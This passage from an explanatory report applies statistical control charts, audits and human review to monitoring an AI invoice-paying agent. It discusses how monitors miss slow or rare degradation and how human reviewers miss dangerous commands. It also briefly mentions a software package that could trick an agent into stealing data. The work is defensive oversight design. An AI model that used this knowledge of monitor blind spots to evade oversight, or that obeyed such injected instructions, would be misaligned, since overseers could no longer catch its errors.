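| 2 | 21.6 | $21,600 | $12,900 | $34,500 |
| 3 | 6.5 | $6,500 | $21,100 | $27,600 |
| 4 | 2.2 | $2,200 | $29,700 | $31,900 |
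| 5 | 0.8 | $800 | $38,500 | $39,300 |

A limit of 3 has the lowest total cost of the four. If an investigation cost $5,000, perhaps because the company stopped all payments while it investigated, the total would be about $53,500 at h = 3 and $40,600 at h = 4, so the limit should be 4. The total changes slowly near its minimum, which helps because the company has to guess how often its agent will degrade.

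Economic design can go wrong because it counts only the costs someone has entered. If an investigation costs $200, the cheapest limit in the table becomes h = 2, which would give the company about 22 false alarms a year and two real ones. People who find nothing eleven times out of twelve will probably start to close alarms without looking, and could miss the two real ones. The calculation leaves out this risk. A sensible compromise is to first cap false alarms at a rate the staff will take seriously, then choose the cheapest limit within that cap. A cap of one a month rules out h = 2 and leaves h = 3 as the cheapest choice, even with $200 investigations.

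### Deciding how many payments to audit

The delay in days depends on the audit rate as much as on h. At h = 4, the CUSUM needs 206 audits to detect the degraded state, which takes about four days at 50 audits a day and two days at 100. False alarms also come twice as often at 100 a day, because their frequency depends on the number of audits too. A fair comparison therefore adjusts h to keep one false alarm every 115 days:

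| Audits a day | Alarm limit h | Delay | Extra loss per degradation | Yearly cost of audits at $6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.4 | 6.7 days | $24,100 | $37,500 |
| 50 | 4.0 | 4.1 days | $14,800 | $75,000 |
| 100 | 4.7 | 2.5 days | $8,900 | $150,000 |

The audits cost far more than the alarms. If the agent degrades twice a year, doubling the audits from 50 to 100 a day saves about $12,000 a year but costs another $75,000. Halving them to 25 saves $37,500 but adds about $18,600 in losses. If the audits were used only for the alarm, the company should do fewer of them. The agent would have to degrade more than four times a year for 50 audits a day to be cheaper than 25.

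The audit has other uses, though, such as checking the agent's estimates near the case threshold. At 25 audits a day, collecting the evidence that took 60 days in the earlier example would take 120. The calculation also assumes that the error rate rises to only 5%. A worse failure costs more per day, which makes a fast alarm more valuable, but it also produces errors faster, so the chart needs fewer audits to detect it.

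### Restarting after an alarm

When the company believes it has fixed the agent, it has to restart the chart. If it starts the sum at zero, it assumes that the repair worked, which it still needs to check. The usual solution is a headstart, which starts the sum at h/2 so that less new evidence will raise an alarm. If the repair worked, correct payments soon bring the sum down to zero.

A headstart has little effect on false alarms. In Saccucci and colleagues' example, starting at half the limit (h/2) cuts the delay from 527 items to 335 if the process is still bad, while the average time to a false alarm falls by less than 5%. They report that the chemical company DuPont has run more than 100,000 CUSUMs a day, almost always with this headstart.

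Headstarts have also misled researchers who compare charts. The geometric CUSUM, which counts the good items between faults, is mathematically equivalent to a Bernoulli CUSUM, but starting it at zero gives it a small hidden headstart. Some studies found it faster only because they compared it with a Bernoulli CUSUM that had no headstart. A designer choosing between products should ask whether the advertised detection delay applies to a chart that has just started or to one that has been running for months, because most real changes will happen when the chart has already been running for a long time.

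### Failures too rare to chart

Charts work for the invoice agent because it makes mistakes every day. Suppose the company instead wants to detect a doubling in the rate of a serious failure, such as paying a sanctioned firm, from one payment in 10,000 to two. A failure then scores ln 2 = +0.693 and a correct payment about −0.0001. At h = 4, the approximation gives an average delay of roughly 78,000 audited actions, and overshoot would add to that. At 50 audits a day, the delay is more than six years. In that time the agent would execute over 1.5 million payments, including about 150 more failures than at the old rate.

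Better statistics cannot fix this, since the CUSUM is already close to the fastest possible chart. The difficulty is that correct payments carry almost no information when failures are rare, so the chart has to wait for failures. For rare events, the number it needs depends on how many times more common they have become:

failures before the alarm ≈ (h − 1) ÷ (ln ρ − 1 + 1/ρ)

Here ρ is the new failure rate divided by the old one. At h = 4, the chart detects a doubling after about 16 failures, whether the original rate was one in a thousand or one in a million. It detects a tenfold rise after two or three.

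Control charts can therefore detect large increases in rare failures. Saccucci and colleagues give a chart for a sixfold rise, from 3 to 18 faults per 10,000 items. It raises a false alarm about once every 30,000 items and detects the rise after about 1,500 items, which contain two or three faults on average. Crowder describes similar charts for electronic components. These charts raise an alarm after two, three or four failures close together. When Crowder applied one to old test records, the results suggested a problem during earlier production. The company then used the chart to monitor new production in real time.

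The company can learn of some rare failures without an audit. If a bank reports every payment to a sanctioned firm, the company can chart all 1,000 payments a day instead of the 50 it audits, which cuts the time to detect a doubling of the failure rate from six years to about 78 working days. The geometric form of the CUSUM is convenient here because it needs updating only when a failure occurs. But the alarm comes sooner only because the chart collects failures faster, so the company still suffers about 16 of them before the alarm.

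An alarm after the second or third failure may be tolerable when each failure costs a few thousand dollars. If one failure could close the company, that alarm comes too late. Lowering h doesn't help, because even the most sensitive chart can't signal until at least one failure has happened. A hard limit that checks every payee against the sanctions list acts before the first failure.

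## Choosing what to chart and keeping the baseline valid

The CUSUM for the invoice agent relies on 50 audits a day, which cost $300. The company already has other figures for every invoice at almost no extra cost, such as the agent's escalation and tool failure rates. Charts of those figures would react faster, but any of them can rise while the agent works well or stay level while wrong payments increase.

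### Five candidate measures

| Measure | What a rise can mean | How late the truth arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the random audit | The agent got worse, the invoices got harder, or the auditor got stricter | Within a day, but for only 50 payments |
| Corrections by reviewers | More wrong proposals, more careful reviewers, or an agent that escalates the right cases more often | Hours or days, and only for escalated invoices |
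| Escalation rate | More unusual invoices, a less confident agent, or a changed threshold | The rate is known at once, but whether the escalations were needed only after review |
| Agent's estimated chance of error | Harder invoices, or a new model that uses the scale differently | The estimates are known at once, but checking them takes weeks of audits |
| Tool failures | An outage, an expired password, or an agent that calls the tool wrongly | The failure is known at once, but its effect on payments only after an audit |

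AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends charting behaviour as well as results. It lists escalation rates, tool choices and confidence scores, and says that subtle drift appears in these measures first, but gives no data for this. The claim is plausible for an expired password, which causes tool failures within minutes but may not cause an audited error until the next day.

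Charting agreement between repeated samples can fail badly when the agent is wrong in the same way each time. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, had three models keep track of things like budgets and warehouse stock over 100 turns, with one question per turn. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Over the same period, the similarity between repeated samples of its reasoning rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so an alarm for falling similarity would not have gone off. A model that has adopted a wrong total can reason from it in much the same way every time. Agreement between the repeated answers did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but only slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone.

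The main alarm should be based on the audited error rate. Escalation rate and tool failures are also worth charting, mainly because they help explain what changed. But each added chart increases the number of false alarms. Five independent charts that each raise a false alarm every 115 days would together raise one about every 23 days.

### Why reviewed cases mislead

On the hypothetical day, reviewers check 40 invoices and find about five errors, a rate of 13%. The error rate among the other 1,000 invoices is 2%. Suppose a bad update causes 30 more wrong payments a day, all on invoices that the agent still rates as 98% safe, so none of them reaches a reviewer. The reviewers still find about five errors a day, while the company's daily losses rise from $2,400 to $6,000.

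The count of corrections can also rise because the agent has gotten better at recognizing its own mistakes. It then escalates more of them, reviewers correct more of them, and fewer wrong payments go out. A manager who charted only corrections would investigate the rise as if the agent had gotten worse.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back for trial, so a risk score can be checked only on the people judges released. The older term in medicine is verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes how a test's measured accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive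 examination.

### What a random audit corrects

The audit solves this because it samples payments at random. Each audited payment represents 20 executed ones, and each reviewed invoice counts once. If the auditor finds one error and the reviewers find five, the estimated total is 1 × 20 + 5 = 25 errors in 1,040 invoices, or 2.4%. Pooling the 90 checked cases without these weights would give six errors, or 6.7%.

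*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) builds the same weighting into a rule that sends low-confidence decisions to an expert and spot-checks the rest at random. The paper proves that the rule keeps the share of the AI's errors that go unchecked close to a chosen target, even if the cases change over time. The proof requires an expert who always finds the error, enough errors to learn from, and some spot checks of confident decisions. The guarantee gets looser as these spot checks become rarer.

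Having a second language model judge every payment would be cheaper than paying an auditor. The usual method measures the judge's accuracy once and uses those figures to correct all later results. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show how this fails when the judge is less accurate on some cases than others. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents in which three judges recognized 84–88% of successful runs among the shortest third but only 18–48% among the longest third. In their own partly simulated test of four agents, the fixed correction was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Estimates that included a random human audit had a bias below 0.3 points.

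The judge can still help if the audit corrects it. Suppose the judge flags 30 of the day's 1,000 payments. The company starts with 30, adds 20 for every audited error the judge missed, and subtracts 20 for every audited payment it wrongly flagged. The resulting estimate of the day's errors is right on average however bad the judge is, and a good judge makes it less noisy.

Auditing risky payments more often would also reduce the noise, but not by much. In Ameur and colleagues' simulations, a uniform audit had about 8% more variance than the ideal allocation. For the invoice agent, the difference would be about 4%, so the company should keep the uniform audit for its chart. If it also checks extra payments near the case threshold, it should leave those out of the chart or weight them. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) checked an agent's labels by auditing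 293 random records and 25 more from a low-confidence group, but used only the random ones to estimate the agent's reliability.

Their auditors could see the agent's labels, which probably made them more likely to agree. The invoice auditor should work out the right payee and amount before seeing what the agent paid.

Someone will also want to check the running error rate every day. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 cases each, recalculating an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every case. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for repeated checks did so in 99.5%, but it was wider. A CUSUM with a calculated run length already allows for repeated checks, so the company should act on its alarm rather than on a daily interval.

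### Is a flat escalation rate a warning sign?

Panigrahi (2026), the co-founder of a company that sells software to industry, advises manufacturers in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It* to worry if the escalation rate stays flat as volume grows. Panigrahi takes a flat rate as a sign that the model isn't learning to separate routine cases from unusual ones, and compares it to a control chart with no variance, but gives no data for this.

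A process can have a steady average and still vary. If neither the agent nor the mix of invoices changes, the agent should escalate about 40 of 1,040 invoices today and about 80 of 2,080 when volume doubles. Many deployed models don't learn from their work until somebody retrains them, so a stable process has a flat escalation rate.

Too little variation would be suspicious. If the invoices are independent, the daily number should fall between about 28 and 52 on most days. Five days in a row between 38 and 42 would happen by chance only about three times in 1,000. If that happened, the company should check whether someone has capped escalations at 40 a day or the counter has stopped working.

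A steady average can also hide two changes that cancel out, such as harder invoices and a more overconfident agent. Comparing error rates shows whether the agent can tell which cases are more likely to be wrong. This agent can, since the error rate is 13% for invoices it escalates and 2% for those it executes. Panigrahi recommends a similar check of whether the cases flagged as uncertain are the ones that need correcting, which is much better than watching for a steady average.

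### How much data a baseline needs

The usual error rate of 2% has so far been a given, but a real company has to estimate it. An estimate that is too low causes extra false alarms. If the true rate is 2.5%, the first 1,000 audits will still contain 20 errors or fewer almost one time in five. A company that then designs the CUSUM for a rise from 2% to 5% and sets h at 4 expects a false alarm every 115 days, but gets one about every 39 days. A baseline that is too high makes false alarms rarer and detection slower.

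*A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) notes that published run lengths often assume the true baseline is known. When the baseline is estimated, some companies' charts are too sensitive and others aren't sensitive enough. A good average across those charts doesn't help a company whose own chart performs badly. A vendor that promises a false-alarm rate should say whether it holds for each customer's baseline or only on average.

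AWS suggests collecting two to four weeks of data. Four weeks of data from the invoice agent include about 20,800 decisions, enough to estimate its escalation rate to within 0.3 percentage points. They include only 1,000 audit results, so an audited error rate of 2% would have a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way. Reducing that margin to 0.5 points takes about 3,000 audits, or 60 working days.

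### Errors that come in clumps

Errors with a shared cause provide less information than the same number of independent errors. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on ten tasks from each of 40 software repositories. In 18.8% of the simulations, treating the tasks as independent led to a false claim that some systems differed. Treating each repository as a unit cut this to 3.5%.

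The invoice company can check its daily audit counts for the same problem. Suppose the counts average one error a day over the baseline period. Their variance would be 0.98 if errors were independent, but it is actually 2 because suppliers' new templates sometimes cause dozens of errors in a morning. The three-sigma limit then rises from 3.97 to 5.24, so the alarm should go off at six errors in a day's audit instead of four.

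Wider limits make real changes harder to detect. The company can instead count all of a day's errors from one supplier's template as a single event, which brings the data closer to what a CUSUM assumes. It should still record all the money lost.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Heart surgeons have a similar problem, because some patients are far more likely to die than others regardless of who operates. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, used records of 6,994 operations at a British centre. Their baseline was the first two years, which had 2,218 operations and 143 deaths. They estimated each patient's risk of death from a standard score based on age, diabetes and other factors, and the estimates ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

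Their CUSUM compares each result with that patient's own risk p. To detect a rise in the odds of failure by a factor R, the scores are:

- failure: ln(R ÷ (1 − p + Rp))
- success: ln(1 ÷ (1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, the death of a patient in the lowest risk group adds 0.67 to the sum, and the death of a high-risk patient adds 0.26. If the patient survives, the sum falls by 0.024 for the low-risk patient and by 0.43 for the high-risk patient.

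Two signals on the unadjusted charts disappeared after the adjustment. The first, in late 1994, was an alarm for poor results by an experienced surgeon who had harder patients. The second, in early 1995, indicated that trainee surgeons were unusually good, with a death rate of only 2.5%. The trainees got the easy patients, and when an operation went wrong, a senior surgeon took over and the case counted as the senior's.

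An agent that escalates its hard cases resembles those trainees. If the company lowers the case threshold, the payments the agent still executes become easier and its audited error rate falls, even though the agent hasn't improved.

Suppose 10% of executed invoices are scans, with an error rate of 6.5%, and the rest are electronic, with a rate of 1.5%. The overall rate is 2%. The company then takes over a business whose suppliers still use paper, and scans rise to 40%. The overall rate becomes 3.5% although the agent is as good as before on each type. The unadjusted CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 11 days on average. The risk-adjusted scores, designed for the same rise in odds as before (R = 2.58), are:

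| Invoice | Usual error rate | Score if wrong | Score if correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic | 1.5% | +0.924 | −0.023 |
| Scanned | 6.5% | +0.850 | −0.098 |

A correct scanned payment now subtracts about four times as much from the sum as a correct electronic one, so the extra scans don't raise it.

The company is still losing an extra $1,800 a day. The adjusted chart shows only that the agent isn't the cause, so it makes sense to plot the unadjusted loss beside it. The remedy may be to ask the new suppliers for electronic invoices.

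The risk factors should be ones the agent can't influence, such as the file type or the supplier's age. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons who supply subjective risk ratings can inflate them until their results look better than predicted. Using the agent's own estimated chance of error as p would create the same problem, because if an update made the agent both worse and less confident, the extra errors would be counted as expected.

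How the risk-adjusted scores are added up also affects how quickly a chart detects a change. Simpler charts plot actual deaths minus expected deaths. Steiner and colleagues compared this method with their own scores, setting both to give one false alarm per 9,600 operations. Their scores detected a doubling of the odds of death after 215 operations on average, compared with 485 for the simpler method. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, still recommended the risk-adjusted CUSUM over a widely used chart of the simpler kind.

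### The Shipman case

Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients before his arrest in 1998. In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a risk-adjusted form of Wald's test to the deaths of his older patients. The test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 12 years later, in 1997, depending on both the data source and the death rate used for comparison.

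The earlier date was only theoretical. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) points out that nobody had data at the time on death rates among individual family doctors' patients. It also describes a later trial of CUSUMs on 1,009 doctors for 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm limit. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their results. The records contained too little about patients' health to adjust for this, although the researchers had widened the limits to allow for unmeasured differences.

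Spiegelhalter and Best conclude that such charts should be a screening tool that starts a cautious investigation. The same applies to a company that charts many agents or suppliers separately. An alarm on one of a thousand charts is weak evidence of a fault, and the first thing to check is whether the cases on that chart are unusual.

### Fixed and moving baselines

An agent's normal behaviour also changes for good reasons, such as when the company gives it a new tool, the vendor releases a better model, or the department starts to use it for expense claims. A fixed baseline then no longer describes the agent's normal behaviour, but a moving baseline, recalculated from recent data, adjusts to the change.

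*Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed control limits with limits updated from recent data in simulated groups of five agents. The agents asked each other questions, and the correct answers to some of them changed over time. The chart plotted a summary of how the whole group's answers changed. When its limits were fixed from an early period, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers, but it raised few alarms when the limits came from the latest 200 steps.

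Helm and colleagues prove that after a sudden, lasting shift, the chart with a moving baseline is more likely to raise an alarm only until its window has filled with data from after the shift. From then on, alarms are no more likely than if nothing had happened. A CUSUM that uses a moving baseline has the same weakness. A moving baseline can also absorb slow change, whatever its cause, without an alarm. The proof assumes independent observations and the simulated agents were simple, but the mechanism doesn't depend on either.

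AWS lists setting a baseline only once, at deployment, as a common mistake. It recommends weekly rolling windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents, and it sells a monitoring service whose baselines update automatically. A rolling baseline would be dangerous for the invoice agent's error rate. Even with the limit fixed at four errors, the daily count misses the degraded state for five days in a row about one time in four. By then, a weekly window would have absorbed the degraded state into the baseline, and the company could go on losing an extra $3,600 a day.

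A monthly window has the same problem with slower declines. Suppose the error rate rises by a quarter of a point each month. Each month's 1,000 audits then contain two or three more errors than the last, which is less than the ordinary variation of four or five. After a year the rate has risen from 2% to 5%, though no month looked much worse than the one before. Steiner and colleagues criticized an earlier heart-surgery chart for this problem. That chart, from *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate* (1998), kept updating its standard from past results. They accepted that updating helps when the first estimate is poor.

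Fixed and moving baselines suit different measures, which reduces the conflict between them. The simulated agents' answers were supposed to change, so a chart with a fixed baseline was bound to raise alarms. The company can let the baseline move for tool use and escalation rate, where a change is only a reason to investigate, and keep it fixed for audited errors, because wrong payments should never increase. A few times a year, it should also compare the current behavioural baseline with the original to see how far many small updates have moved it.

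Some designs fall between a fixed baseline and a continually updated one. Zago and Capizzi (2023), in *Cautious learning*, describe the two as opposite ends of a trade-off, in which a fixed baseline needs a lot of data to work well. Capizzi and Masarotto (2020), in *Guaranteed in-control control chart performance with cautious parameter learning*, update the baseline only after a delay. They found that this made false-alarm rates more consistent and detected real changes much better than simply widening the limits. The delay gives the chart time to raise an alarm before bad data enter the baseline, but data from a decline too slow to trigger an alarm will still enter it.

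### Alarm rules that do not transfer

Alarm settings tuned on one model may work poorly on its replacement. Şenol tuned alarm rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. In the test dialogues, the questions became harder or easier at planned points, and the model received a correct summary of the situation at every turn, which prevented the early collapse in accuracy. Within 33 turns of a change, a CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 drifts with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A rule based on the coherence of the reasoning signalled in 11 of the 18 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but it also signalled in 6 and 3, respectively, of 12 dialogues whose difficulty never changed.

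The misses were due partly to the change of model and partly to a delay in the CUSUM, which used averages over 20 turns and ignored the first 20 averages. It therefore could not raise an alarm before turn 40, after some of the changes had already happened. Şenol later removed this delay, and the revised CUSUM caught 14 and 15 of the 18. However, limits that had caused no false alarms in 12 steady dialogues with GPT-4o-mini caused three in 12 with Llama. These models are older and fairly small, but being newer does not make a model's scores more likely to match its predecessor's.

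One dialogue is also too short to show much. Şenol derives the smallest change that a window of n results can reveal, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection:

smallest detectable change ≈ (1.64 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) ÷ √n

Here σ is √(p(1 − p)), calculated before and after the change. With an accuracy of 80% and a window of 20 turns, accuracy has to fall by 24 points to be detected. Pooling 18 dialogues reduces this to five points. For the invoice agent, 1,000 audits can reveal a rise from 2% to about 3.2%. Each figure is for a single check, so a chart checked every day needs a larger change or more data. A company with several copies of the same agent should pool their audits before trying to monitor each copy separately.

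In Şenol's dialogues without the summaries, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns, before any detector had a baseline. A chart misses this collapse, just as it misses an agent that has performed badly from the start, because it has no record of good performance to compare against.

### Resetting after a known change

A reset should follow a recorded change, such as a new model, tool or type of task. An alarm without a known cause is a reason to investigate, and resetting the chart at that point would erase the evidence. When the invoice agent gets a new model, the company can proceed as follows:

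1. Record the date and the version, and save the old baseline and the current value of the CUSUM. Mark the break on the chart so that nobody later averages across it.
2. Restart the sum at h/2, and keep the old error rates and alarm limit for now. The company's tolerance for wrong payments has not changed just because the model has.
3. Audit 150 payments a day instead of 50 for the next 20 working days. This costs an extra $12,000 and provides the 3,000 results that a usable baseline needs. It also shortens the average delay in detecting a rise to 5% from about four days to less than a day and a half.
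4. Keep the case threshold strict until labels from the new model support a looser one. Ameur and colleagues' guarantees for running estimates also lapse after an update.
5. Compare the new error rate with what the company can afford before making it the baseline. A steady 3% costs $3,600 a day, and a reset would turn it into the normal level.
6. If the rate has fallen, lower the baseline too. Steiner and colleagues give the same advice for surgery, because a chart set for worse results is slow to detect a decline. If the new model has a 1% error rate and the chart still treats 2% as normal, the rate could double again, at a cost of $1,200 a day, without looking unusual.
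7. Recalculate the alarm limits for the escalation rate, confidence scores and tool failures from the new model's own data.

A company whose vendor updates the model every month would barely finish one baseline before it needed the next. It can avoid most of this work for the main chart by basing the CUSUM's two error rates on its costs, with 2% as acceptable and 5% as intolerable, instead of on the agent's past performance. The chart then needs no new baseline after an update, and it will also raise an alarm if the agent has performed badly since it was installed.

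## Fitting escalations to what human reviewers can catch

Every rule so far ends by escalating something to a human reviewer. Each review costs the company $6 regardless of the outcome, but it prevents the $120 loss only if the reviewer notices the error and stops the payment. The share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop is their catch rate. Evidence from hospitals, laboratories and programming agents suggests that this rate can be very low, especially when errors are rare.

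### Why most flags are false

Suppose an automatic screen catches 90% of bad actions and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones. If one action in 1,000 is bad, 100,000 actions include 100 bad ones, and the screen flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 good ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, or 8%, are right, so a reviewer sees about 11 false alarms for every real problem.

Even if the screen caught every bad action, only 9% of its flags would be right, because nearly all of them come from good actions. At the current catch rate, wrongly flagging 0.1% of good actions instead of 1% would raise that share to 47%. The designer could also run a second automatic check on flagged actions before human review. If it keeps 90% of the bad ones and clears 90% of the good ones, 81 bad and 100 good actions remain, so 45% of the flags are right. The second check would miss nine more bad actions, and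 it works this well only if its mistakes are independent of the first's.

The invoice agent's ordinary errors are common enough to avoid the worst of this. About one in eight of the 40 invoices above its 5% threshold is wrong. Fraudulent changes to bank details are much harder for a reviewer to catch, because the reviewer approves about 600 genuine changes for every fraud.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

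Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in 77 intensive-care beds for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false, close to the 92% for the hypothetical screen. Even the true alarms seldom required action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

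Staff who hear this many useless alarms stop responding to them, which is called alarm fatigue. In a 2010 case, a patient's monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and none of the staff on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites several studies in which more than 60% of alarms got no timely response. I don't think carelessness explains this, because a nurse who responded to every alarm would spend most of the shift on false ones.

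Drew and colleagues traced many of the alarms to settings that nobody had adjusted for the patient, and to monitors that kept sounding alarms for a condition the staff already knew about. They recommend that an alarm for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, sound only when the condition starts or stops. Similarly, if a supplier's file has no bank details, the invoice agent should escalate that once and hold the supplier's other invoices until someone answers.

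### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they look at every case. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect.

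*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably change when targets became rare, but they became much more inclined to answer "absent". This inclination shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be an overestimate. If the same is true of invoice review, a reviewer who approves a wrong payment may be able to recognise the error but have stopped expecting one.

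Reviewers may also miss rare errors because they get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter and repeatedly asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the letter was rare. Planting more errors should help a reviewer who no longer expects any, but a reviewer whose mind wanders may benefit more from shorter sessions.

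### A test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of human review in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. An automatic classifier, which checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

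The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

A second reviewer adds little if it tends to miss the same cases as the first. People stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, so having the same people review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

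The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could easily explain the drop, but people who click through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the number of prompts before the dangerous one.

The testers worked in a test environment, with no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

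Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That is weak evidence of carelessness by itself, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those users probably just want a different approach, so 39% isn't a catch rate, but it does suggest that people read plans before they answer.

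Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so the manual group may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, that mode will look safer than it is.

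On 8 August 2026, the software developer Simon Willison agreed that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about attacks. One worry was a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a tool that secretly steals data. He couldn't see how any version of the classifier would stop that, and he prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. The hard limits on the invoice agent follow the same principle.

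### A test in which errors were common

Yan (2026) found a much higher catch rate in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

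The higher share of wrong actions is one likely reason. The session was also short, and the prompts described each action in plain language. Some of the seven were mild. For example, 88% of this group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have welcomed the call.

Two other groups saw fewer prompts, and neither did better. In one, a model approved eight actions and sent ten to people, including all seven that went too far. People blocked only 53.9% of those seven, even though they were most of what people saw. In the other group, people first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, but when prompted, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far. Yan recruited part of this group separately, which weakens the comparison. Still, cutting prompts from 18 to about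 10 probably does little for people who aren't yet tired. The gains should be larger for people who face hundreds.

### The threshold with a catch rate

The earlier formula for fallible reviewers applies only if they decide each case afresh. For those who just approve or stop the agent's proposal, let e be the chance that the proposal is wrong and c the catch rate. If the agent acts alone, the expected loss is e × $120. If it escalates, the company pays $6 and still loses e × (1 − c) × $120 on the errors that the reviewer lets through. Escalating is cheaper when e × c × $120 is greater than $6, so in general:

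escalate when e > cost of a review ÷ (catch rate × cost of an error)

For the invoice agent, a catch rate of 80% gives an escalation threshold of 6.3%, and the testers' catch rate of 13.6% gives 37%. At the 5% catch rate seen after 50 prompts, the threshold is 100%, so a review would break even only if the invoice were certain to be wrong.

The next table shows the total cost of reviews and wrong payments at three catch rates for the invented day of 1,040 invoices.

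| Case threshold | Reviews | Catch rate 100% | Catch rate 80% | Catch rate 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 440 | $3,660 | $4,063 | $5,402 |
| 3% | 140 | $2,760 | $2,983 | $3,724 |
| 5% | 40 | $2,640 | $2,767 | $3,190 |
| 8% | 20 | $2,676 | $2,772 | $3,091 |
| No reviews | 0 | $3,036 | $3,036 | $3,036 |

With the weakest reviewers, the company would save money by sending them nothing. With reviewers who catch 80%, it could spend $12 on each of the 40 reviews instead of $6 and still do slightly better than with no reviews. It should therefore try to improve the reviews before abandoning them.

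Reviewers may also stop correct payments. If they do this to a share f of them, and each one costs the company W, the rule becomes:

escalate when e > (cost of a review + f × W) ÷ (catch rate × cost of an error + f × W)

The people who reviewed every action in Yan's study blocked about 6% of the actions that the task required. If the invoice agent's reviewers wrongly stop payments at the same rate and catch 80% of errors, and each wrongly stopped payment costs $15 in late fees and apologies, the agent's threshold rises from 6.3% to 7.1%.

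A poor catch rate also weakens the hard limits. The limit on changed bank details costs $7,500 a year and saves $4,000 for every fraud it stops. At a catch rate of 80%, it pays for itself if thieves try about 2.3 times a year, but at 13.6% they would have to try 14 times. The required phone call to the supplier keeps this catch rate high because it doesn't depend on the reviewer noticing anything odd on the screen.

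The 13.6% is for dangerous programming commands, so the company shouldn't use it for invoices. It has to measure its own reviewers.

### Fewer and better questions

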